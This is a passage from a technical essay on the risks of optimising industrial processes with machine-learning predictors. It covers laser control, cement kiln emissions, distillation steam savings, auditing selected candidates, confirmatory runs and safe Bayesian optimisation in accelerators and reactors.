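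The input that identifies the campaign reduced the error by about a third, because it let the model learn a separate correction for each campaign. It can't help with a new campaign, because none of its existing values would be correct. The test of the recommended settings was in effect a new campaign, with different probes and an unknown cathode condition, but the model treated it as part of the second campaign. Testing across campaigns was therefore a better guide to the error in the absolute values than testing on held-out runs from the same campaigns.

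### Two laser predictors with similar errors

Machines that print metal parts use a laser to melt powder along a path. At a sharp corner, the laser turns back over metal that is still hot and can overheat it. In *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026) simulated a laser moving over a steel plate and adjusted its power to try to keep the highest surface temperature between 760 and 800 kelvin. The context included the laser's path, because the shape of the printed part determines that path.

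A neural network predicted the peak temperature for the next five 0.125-millisecond time steps. Its inputs were the planned power, the laser's position and speed, the current peak temperature and the temperatures at the points the laser would reach next. The optimiser searched for a sequence of powers that kept the predicted temperature within the limits. It applied the first power in the sequence, read the new temperatures from the simulation and repeated the search.

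Halilovic and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on 320 simulations each. The first was trained only on smooth scanning patterns (straight back-and-forth lines and spirals). For the second, 40 per cent of the training paths had many sharp corners. Both networks then controlled the laser on a diagonal path that was in neither training set.

| Result on the diagonal path | Trained on smooth paths | Trained with corners |
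|---|---|---|
| Typical error with randomly varying power (K) | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Largest error during control (K) | 91.1 too low | 37.7 too high |
| Highest true temperature (K) | 851.1 | 801.4 |
| Time steps above 800 K | 22 | 1 |
| Share of time steps below 760 K (%) | 19 | 36 |

In the test with randomly varying power, the first network looked slightly better. During control, it predicted a temperature far below the true one at the sharp corner, so the optimiser did not reduce the power in time. This error had not shown up in the test because random power rarely brings the metal close to 800 kelvin just as the laser turns back. The controller keeps the metal close to that limit nearly all the time, so this combination occurs at the first sharp corner.

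With the new training data, the amount by which the temperature exceeded the limit fell from 51.1 to 1.4 K. The worst prediction error changed from 91.1 K too low to 37.7 K too high, which is safer but still large. The reduction from 91 K to 1.4 K in the paper's summary compares the old prediction error with the new temperature excess.

The two networks differed only in their training paths, so comparing them directly tests the effect of better coverage of corners. The comparison uses one test path and one network of each kind. When Halilovic and colleagues trained another network on the data with corners, the highest temperature on the same path was 798.0 K instead of 801.4 K. Retraining can therefore change the result by a few kelvin, but the 50 K difference between the two kinds of network is far too large to come from retraining.

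Including the corners worsened results on two familiar paths because they replaced smooth paths in a dataset of fixed size. With the first network, the temperature never exceeded the limit on either path. With the second, it exceeded the limit by 5.8 K for one step on a path of straight lines and by up to 2.7 K for five steps on a spiral.

Halilovic and colleagues removed these smaller violations by lowering the optimiser's temperature limit from 800 to 787 K. They chose the 13 K margin from held-out data, where the network under-predicted the temperature by less than 13.2 K in 95 per cent of cases. With the same network and the lower limit, the true temperature stayed below 800 K on all three paths, and the average power fell by less than half a per cent.

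This comparison isolates the effect of the margin, but the violations the margin removed were no larger than 5.8 K. The spiral run reached 799.5 K, so the margin was barely enough there. A 13 K margin could hardly have made up for the first network's 91 K error, and nobody tried that combination. The margin may also be too small, because the held-out data were short stretches of simulation that overlapped with those used for training. Holding out whole simulations would have avoided this overlap.

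A controller can also avoid violations because its model's errors happen to be on the safe side. Halilovic and colleagues tested a third network that predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction into the next. With this network, the temperature never exceeded 800 K, even without a margin, so it would have looked like the best of the three if only violations were counted. But on the diagonal path its predictions were 19.4 K too high on average, so the optimiser kept the power too low and the metal was below 760 K for 64 per cent of the time.

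All of this took place in simulation. Each decision took the optimiser about 41 milliseconds, roughly 330 times the interval between decisions, so it is still too slow to control a real laser. The study used neither a density estimate nor an ensemble, so it doesn't show whether either would have detected the corner in advance.

### Predicted savings at a cement kiln

Cement kilns emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. In *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control*, Fayaz, Montiel-Bohorquez and colleagues (2026) used two years of minute-by-minute records from a North American plant to look for settings that reduce these emissions. The seven settings include air flows, fuel rates, fan speed and the pressure at the kiln inlet. The typical prediction error was 7.4 per cent.

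The search could move each setting by at most 5 per cent from its recorded value. It could not increase total fuel use or change the raw material, and two penalties based on Mahalanobis distance discouraged unusual combinations. Separate models then checked that the plant would still produce the same quantity of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, and that its quality would be acceptable.

Predicted emissions were 34 per cent lower on average in 3,761 ordinary cases and 64 per cent lower in 19 cases with very high emissions. Fayaz and colleagues write that no operating plant uses the system yet, so nobody has run these settings. The predicted reductions also come from the model that the optimiser searched, so the optimizer's curse may have inflated them.

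The averages leave out 179 cases. In 21 of them, the recommendation failed the production checks. In the other 158, which started with fairly low emissions, the final figure was higher than the initial one. If the 21 failures are counted as no change and the other 158 cases are given the paper's average increase of 18 per cent, the overall reduction would be about 32 per cent.

Those 158 cases are odd, because a search for lower predicted emissions could have stayed close to the initial settings. Fayaz and colleagues attribute them to the kiln already being near its best. Alternatively, the initial figures may be measurements and the final ones predictions. Predictions usually vary less than measurements, so they tend to be too high when emissions are low and too low when emissions are high. If the figures do differ in this way, part of the 64 per cent reduction would appear even if the settings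 had not changed.

The Mahalanobis penalties were probably too weak to matter much. The two have the same form, and their weights are 0.20 and 0.15. For seven settings, the squared distance of the records from their mean averages about 7. If emissions enter the formula in parts per million, and both penalties use the same records, a typical record has a total penalty of about

0.35 × 7 ≈ 2.5 parts per million.

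A setting at the usual 95 per cent cut-off, where the squared distance is about 14, has a penalty of about 5. The average predicted reduction in ordinary cases was 114 parts per million, from 324 to 210. The penalty could cancel that reduction only if the squared distance rose by more than 300. On this reading, the search stayed near the data mainly because of the limit of 5 per cent on each setting.

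Fayaz and colleagues also compared each recommendation with the most similar moment in the plant's history and found a similarity above 98 per cent. The 5 per cent limit makes a high score likely in any case, because the search starts from a recorded moment and so always has at least one record nearby. For a setting whose recorded values range from near zero to its maximum, a change of 5 per cent can reduce the similarity by at most about 5 points. The score also adds up the differences in each setting separately, so it doesn't show whether the settings changed in an unusual combination.

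None of these checks addresses confounding. The kiln's control system adjusts the fan speed to hold the inlet pressure at a target, and both fan speed and inlet pressure are among the seven settings. As with the steam controller, the records may therefore show how the controller responds to disturbances as well as how the kiln responds to the fan. Fayaz and colleagues warn that their analysis of each setting's influence describes statistical patterns, not causes.

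### Steam use before and after a new dashboard

Evonik, a German chemical company, uses hybrid models to advise operators at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. One helps run a distillation process that separates 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from similar molecules. Operators of such plants often use more steam than necessary to make sure the product is pure enough. The model searches for conditions that save steam while keeping the product within specification. A dashboard shows the result to the operators, who decide whether to follow it.

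Most of the training data came from a simulation rather than the plant. According to Evonik, engineers built a conventional simulation from physical models and laboratory data, checked it against operating records, and then ran more than a million scenarios to train the faster model. This is a sensible approach when records cover few conditions. But the predictor can then recommend settings that lie within its training distribution even though the plant has never run them. The reliability of such a recommendation depends on the simulation, which the engineers could check only against conditions the plant had run.

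The trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that average daily steam use was 6 per cent lower after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024, and that the product stayed within its specification. Its source is a paper by Evonik researchers, published in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* in October 2026. Evonik's own article also gives about 6 per cent, but for specific steam consumption, which normally means steam per tonne of product.

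Daily steam use can fall simply because a column makes less product. Suppose a column uses 100 tonnes of steam a day to make 50 tonnes of product. If output falls to 47 tonnes and efficiency stays the same, daily steam use falls by 6 per cent but steam per tonne does not change. Specific consumption, the steam used per tonne of product, is therefore better evidence of a real saving.

Even so, a before-and-after comparison shows only that steam use changed at about the time the dashboard was introduced. The feedstock, weather or state of the equipment may also have changed. Evonik mentions a sharp rise in energy prices, which would have given operators a reason to save steam with or without the dashboard. Adjusting for recorded differences in feedstock and output would strengthen the comparison, but it couldn't separate the effect of the model's advice from the effect of the extra attention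 a new dashboard attracts. Alternating days with and without the advice, as in the cooling trials, would deal with most of these problems, although operators might remember what they had learned on the days with advice.

Operators reviewed the recommendations, so the saving is weak evidence that the models would be safe without human review. Experienced staff may have rejected the worst recommendations, and neither account gives the share that they followed. Evonik is working on sending the recommendations directly to the plant's control systems.

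### Which checks an experiment isolated

Only the laser study changed one safeguard at a time and measured the effect on control. The cooling and plasma teams compared some of their choices, but only by looking at predictions.

| Safeguard | Case | Comparison with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data with sharp corners | Laser | Yes, in simulated control |
| Margin of 13 K below the limit | Laser | Yes, in simulated control |
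| Separate, smaller sets of inputs | Cooling | Predictions only |
| Input identifying the campaign | Plasma | Predictions only |
| No weight decay, to keep the ensemble's warning | Plasma | Predictions only |
| Penalty on ensemble disagreement | Cooling | None |
| Return to the old controller after a violation | Cooling | None |
| Search limited to recorded ranges | Plasma | None |
| Mahalanobis penalties and 5 per cent limits | Kiln | None, and no trial of the settings |
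| Review by operators | Distillation | None |

The safeguards that weren't tested by comparison may still have been essential. The return to the old controller, for example, is worth having even if the plant never needs it. But an engineer can't use the 9 and 13 per cent savings to decide how large a penalty on disagreement should be, or whether to have one. For density estimates, convex hulls and limits on Mahalanobis distance, the direct comparisons still come from test problems, as in the work of Shi and colleagues and of Zhu and Burer.

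## Testing recommendations before and during use

Keeping the optimiser near past data can rule out the best settings, because a check that rejects unfamiliar settings rejects good ones as well as bad. An engineer who wants gains like those from the lower water temperatures at the cooling plants has to collect evidence beyond the existing records.

The stirred tank's records don't show whether the tank or tube equation is the right one to use, but a single run at 8 minutes would, because the two predictions differ there by almost 8 points. At 5 minutes they differ by only about 2 points, so a run would give weaker evidence, but it would be safer if the product starts to break down after 6 minutes.

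### Auditing the winners of simulated searches

A laboratory that plans to choose many designs with the same predictor can first test how good its choices are. Ma and Zhao propose this audit:

1. Draw a pool of candidates, of the same size and from the same source as in the real search.
2. Find the candidate with the highest prediction.
3. Measure that winner's true outcome.
4. Repeat with fresh pools.

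In one version, the analyst measures the winners of 120 pools and takes the 12th-lowest result as a floor. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 20 per cent of future winners will fall below it. This guarantee does not depend on any assumption about the predictor, because a poor predictor produces a low floor. Noisy measurements require an extra margin.

Measuring random candidates is a much less efficient way to find dangerous errors than measuring winners. Suppose the laboratory will search pools of 100 candidates and wants 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of winners are badly overstated. It can establish this by measuring 299 winners without finding a failure. In the worst case, any badly overstated candidate in a pool wins, so a random check would have to show that only about one candidate in 10,000 is badly overstated, which takes about 30,000 measurements without a failure.

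Testing a predictor on randomly chosen candidates can also lead to rejecting a safe one. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, one cautious model badly overestimated 4.8 per cent of all candidates, but none of the candidates selected as best.

Ma and Zhao also compared the audit with a conformal lower limit calibrated on 120 random candidates. Both methods were designed to fail no more than 20 per cent of the time. On the winning candidates, the conformal limit failed up to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the predictor and the task, while the audited floor failed at most 15 per cent of the time.

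Checking whether the top-ranked candidates resemble the training data would take less work, since it needs no new measurements. In an exploratory test on one task, Ma and Zhao found that this worked for linear models but not for boosted trees. They compared bad models, which usually overestimated their top-ranked candidates, with good models, which did not. Among the linear models, a bad model's top ten candidates lay further from the nearest training record than a good model's 97 per cent of the time. Among the boosted trees the figure was 35 per cent, where guessing would give 50, although only 7 of the 60 tree models were bad.

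A high floor shows that winners are good, but not that they are close to the best in their pools. To test that, the analyst draws one extra candidate in each round, measures both it and the winner, and counts how often it beats the winner by more than a set tolerance. For pools of 100 and a failure rate of at most 10 per cent, this stronger guarantee takes at least 5,990 measurements, compared with about 250 for a floor. Ma and Zhao proved that no other audit could reduce the number of measurements needed for the stronger guarantee by more than a modest factor.

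### Retraining, drift and predictions used as data

An audit result applies only to the fitted predictor, candidate source and pool size that were tested. Retraining the predictor invalidates the result, because two fits of the same kind of model can behave in opposite ways.

The floor from an audit also stops applying when the process changes. Ma and Zhao audited predictors of how well neural-network designs classify one set of images, then used the same predictors for two other image sets. The old floors no longer applied, because the scores now measured something else. A new audit of 120 winners gave a valid floor in all 24 cases.

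They also kept the scores the same and added more weak designs to the source of candidates. The old floors held until about a fifth of the source had changed, and renewed floors held in all 48 cases. Floors may therefore fail gradually, but an analyst rarely knows how far the source has shifted, so repeating the audit is safer.

Predictions must not count as measurements in an audit. Suppose two settings have true yields of 60 and 80 per cent, and the predictor swaps them. A program that stores each prediction as if it were a batch result could add 100 copies of "80" for the worse setting and 100 copies of "60" for the better one. Its confidence intervals would shrink around these values, and it would choose the worse setting without anyone having run a batch. The program can still use predictions to choose what to try next, at the risk of wasting trials if the predictor is bad, but it should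 base its recommendations on measurements.

### What the audits predicted and saved

Ma and Zhao tested the extra-candidate audit on the same 432 predictors they had used to test R². They compared the extra candidate's win rate with the average shortfall in searches of 100 candidates. With thousands of rounds per audit, the rank correlation between the two was 0.89 to 0.99, depending on the task and the training data. For R² it had been as low as 0.33.

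The figures are very high partly because an audit that long almost measures the shortfall directly. With a more practical 120 rounds, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.94, still better than R² in every condition. Even 120 rounds take 240 measurements, a lot for a task with only 576 configurations.

The savings come from a different experiment, which searched for neural-network designs in the top 1 per cent. Random search needs about 100 measurements for each success. When a predictor screened 100 candidates at a time, about a quarter of its top picks were in the top 1 per cent, so each success took about 4 measurements. This is a 25-fold reduction, leaving out the 200 measurements used for training and the 120 for the audit. With these included, finding 100 designs takes about 715 measurements instead of 10,000, a 14-fold reduction.

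The method saves nothing on fewer than about four designs, because the training and audit take more resources than random search. Random search is also an easy standard to beat, and a search that learned from its own measurements would reduce the method's advantage.

An audit doesn't reduce the number of measurements needed to prove which option on a fixed list is best, either. Unless the analyst assumes that similar options have similar outcomes, each option has to be measured separately. With noisy measurements, Ma and Zhao needed an average of 480,555 measurements to prove that the configuration chosen from 1,152 was worse than the best by no more than 5 per cent of the full range of outcomes. An ordinary search that recommended the best configuration it had measured, without any proof, used 340 measurements.

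### Confirmatory runs

A plant manager who needs one recommendation can test it directly with a confirmatory run, which is more useful here than an audit of 120 winners. The plant operates at the recommended settings, and the manager compares the outcome with both the prediction and the current settings. Suppose the yields of single batches have a standard deviation of 2 points. With eight batches at each setting, the standard error of the difference is 1 point. This is enough to confirm a gain of 4 points but not a gain of 1, which would take about 32 batches at each setting. Alternating the two settings, as in the cooling trials, helps keep changes in feedstock or weather from biasing the comparison, but a run in spring does not show how the settings would perform in a heatwave.

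The confirmatory batches should be new. If an engineer tries 20 equally good settings once each, the highest measured yield will average 3.7 points above the setting's true yield, for the same reason that the highest prediction is usually too high. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of 110 studies on real hardware, recommends fitting a model to all the trials and choosing the tested setting with the best estimate rather than the one with the best single reading.

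### Trust regions and small steps

A confirmatory run also shows how well the predictor works near the new settings. A trust-region search uses this result to limit the size of its next step. A common textbook rule is to divide the measured gain by the predicted gain. If the ratio is above 0.75 and the step reached the edge of the region, the region doubles in size. If the ratio is below 0.25, the region shrinks. For example, if the predicted gain is 4 points, a measured gain of 3.6 would double the region, provided the step reached the edge, and a measured gain of 0.5 would shrink it.

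Noise can make this rule give the wrong result. If the true gain is 2 points and the standard error is 1, the measured ratio will be above 0.75 about one time in six. A success also doesn't rule out a sudden drop just beyond the tested settings.

Particle accelerators provide recent examples of widening a search on real equipment, often with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the trials so far and uses its predictions and uncertainty to choose the next one. Kato and Mitsuka (2025), in *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization*, describe its use at SuperKEKB, a collider in Japan. Their tool adjusted three settings that control how particles enter the storage ring. It searched a small box around the current settings for 40 trials, moved the box to the best measured point and repeated the search. Another method, TuRBO, enlarges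 or shrinks its search region depending on how well the search is going. Kato and Mitsuka chose to move the box rather than enlarge it because a bad setting could lose the beam or damage the machine.

Each trial took 40 to 60 seconds, and the tool broke large changes into small steps. No run on the 12 test days triggered an emergency shutdown of the beam. On one day the share of injected current that the ring retained rose from 54.5 to 68.4 per cent, which helped the collider reach a record beam current. On 6 of the 12 days, the gain was larger than ordinary fluctuations could easily explain. Kato and Mitsuka acknowledge that a small search range can trap the search at a local optimum.

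Past data and simulations can give such a search a better start. In *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE*, Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues (2026) tuned eight settings on an accelerator at Los Alamos. They trained one Gaussian process on 2,000 simulated settings and used live trials to train another on how the machine differed from the simulation. They limited how far each setting could move between trials, because abrupt changes can destabilise the accelerator or cause a catastrophic failure. After this search, they switched to a local method that needs no model and can follow a drifting optimum. On the real machine, particle losses at the end of the accelerator fell by about 25 per cent.

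A trusted physical model can also reduce the number of settings that need live trials. In *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026), Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues used such a model to set the beam's focusing at the TRIUMF laboratory in Canada, and tuned only the steering live. This took a sixth to a quarter as many trials as tuning everything live. The control system also limited the range and speed of each change and responded to beam losses.

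### Safe Bayesian optimisation

A limit on step size ignores how close a setting is to danger. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries only settings whose confidence bound clears a safety limit. It needs at least one setting that is already known to be safe. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, use a version with these steps in each round:

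1. Use the trials so far to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the outcome at every setting.
2. Keep the settings whose lower bound clears the limit. These form the safe set.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that could still be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. Add the settings at the edge, where a trial might enlarge the safe set.
4. Of these, try the setting with the widest gap between its bounds.

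Suppose a side reaction fouls a reactor whenever the yield falls below 70 per cent. The only batch so far ran at 180 degrees and yielded 80 per cent. An engineer models the yield with a Gaussian process that has a prior mean of 75, a prior standard deviation of 5 and a length scale of 10 degrees. The bounds are two standard deviations either side of the prediction. The table ignores measurement noise.

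| Temperature | Bounds after the batch at 180 (%) | Bounds after a second batch at 190 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 70.1 to 86.0 | 68.4 to 83.2 |
| 175 | 74.7 to 84.1 | 73.5 to 81.3 |
| 180 | 80 | 80 |
| 185 | 74.7 to 84.1 | 80.9 to 84.4 |
| 190 | 70.1 to 86.0 | 84 |
| 195 | 67.2 to 86.1 | 79.2 to 87.0 |
| 200 | 65.8 to 85.6 | 73.2 to 88.0 |
| 205 | 65.2 to 85.2 | 68.8 to 87.3 |

After the first batch, the safe set runs from 170 to 190. Any of its five settings could be the best, and 170 and 190 have the widest bounds. The engineer tries 190 and gets a yield of 84. The lower bounds at 195 and 200 are now above 70, so the safe set extends to 200, although nobody has run the reactor above 190. Setting 170 drops out because the rise from 180 to 190 suggests lower yields at cooler settings. The next trial is at 200, which has the widest bounds in the new safe set.

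The safety of these trials depends on the assumed length scale and the width of the bounds, and a single batch isn't enough to show which values are right. The first safe set reached 10 degrees either side of 180. It would have reached 20 degrees either side with a length scale of 20 degrees, or less than 7 with bounds of three standard deviations.

SafeOpt's formal guarantee requires confidence intervals whose width is calculated from a limit on how large and irregular the unknown function can be, and engineers rarely know that limit. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of set the width by a rule of thumb instead and so lost the guarantee. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, most applications use a fixed width, such as two or three standard deviations.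 The review also cites a study in which badly chosen model constants led to safety violations.

Fiedler and colleagues propose relying instead on a limit on the slope, which an engineer may find easier to judge. If the yield can't change by more than 1 point per degree and measurements are accurate to within 1 point, a measured yield of 80 at 180 degrees means that every setting within 9 degrees yields at least 70. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) makes no assumption about the function's shape but allows violations at a rate the user chooses.

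Even with correct bounds, SafeOpt can miss the best settings because it can't cross an unsafe region to reach a better safe one (Sukhija, Turchetta and Lindner, 2023). If yields fell below 70 at 210 degrees and recovered at 230, the search would stop before 210.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes how robotics researchers adapted SafeOpt to flying robots. More recently, Tokmak and colleagues used their version of SafeOpt on a real pendulum that a motor-driven arm keeps upright. They tuned two of the controller's constants, with limits on how far the arm and the pendulum could swing. They generated many random functions consistent with the trials and used the highest and lowest values at each setting as the bounds, instead of choosing a width for them.

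In 20 trials, the pendulum wobbled much less by the end and never exceeded a limit. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the guarantee allowed a 10 per cent chance of a violation in each trial and depended on how the functions were generated.

### The cost of a trial and the cost of a mistake

Suppose a new setting has a 70 per cent chance of earning 2,000 dollars a day more than the current one and a 30 per cent chance of earning 3,000 a day less. If the plant adopts it untested for 100 days, the expected gain is 50,000 dollars. A five-day trial that reveals which case is true would let the plant avoid the other 95 days of losses. This adds

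0.3 × 3,000 × 95 = 85,500 dollars

to the expected gain, minus any extra cost of running the trial.

The benefit of a trial is smaller if normal operation would soon reveal the mistake. If operators would notice the losses after 10 days and switch back, the five-day trial prevents only five days of losses, worth 4,500 dollars on average. Careful monitoring may then be enough. A formal trial is worth more when results are slow or noisy, or when the decision is hard to reverse.

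A full-scale trial gives no protection if the setting can cause damage on first use. If a wrong temperature could rupture a vessel, the trial is as dangerous as normal use. Changing the temperature in small steps helps only if warning signs appear before the vessel is in danger. Otherwise the engineer needs a pilot plant or a simulation, and some evidence that the real plant will behave the same way.

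Sometimes no useful test is possible. A company may have to choose the size of a heat exchanger before it builds the plant, or the outcome may take years to appear. In the example above, adopting the new setting untested is worthwhile if its chance of failure is below 2,000 / (2,000 + 3,000), or 40 per cent. If a failure would cost 50,000 dollars a day instead of 3,000, the chance of failure would have to be below 3.8 per cent.

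The predictor can't establish such a low failure rate, but a record of earlier recommendations might. If 77 recommendations from the same unchanged predictor and search had all succeeded in comparable conditions, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 3.8 per cent. Few companies have such a record for settings outside their data. Without one, or other strong evidence such as a well-tested physical law, a company that can't tolerate the failure should choose an option that its data cover well, even if the predicted gain is smaller.
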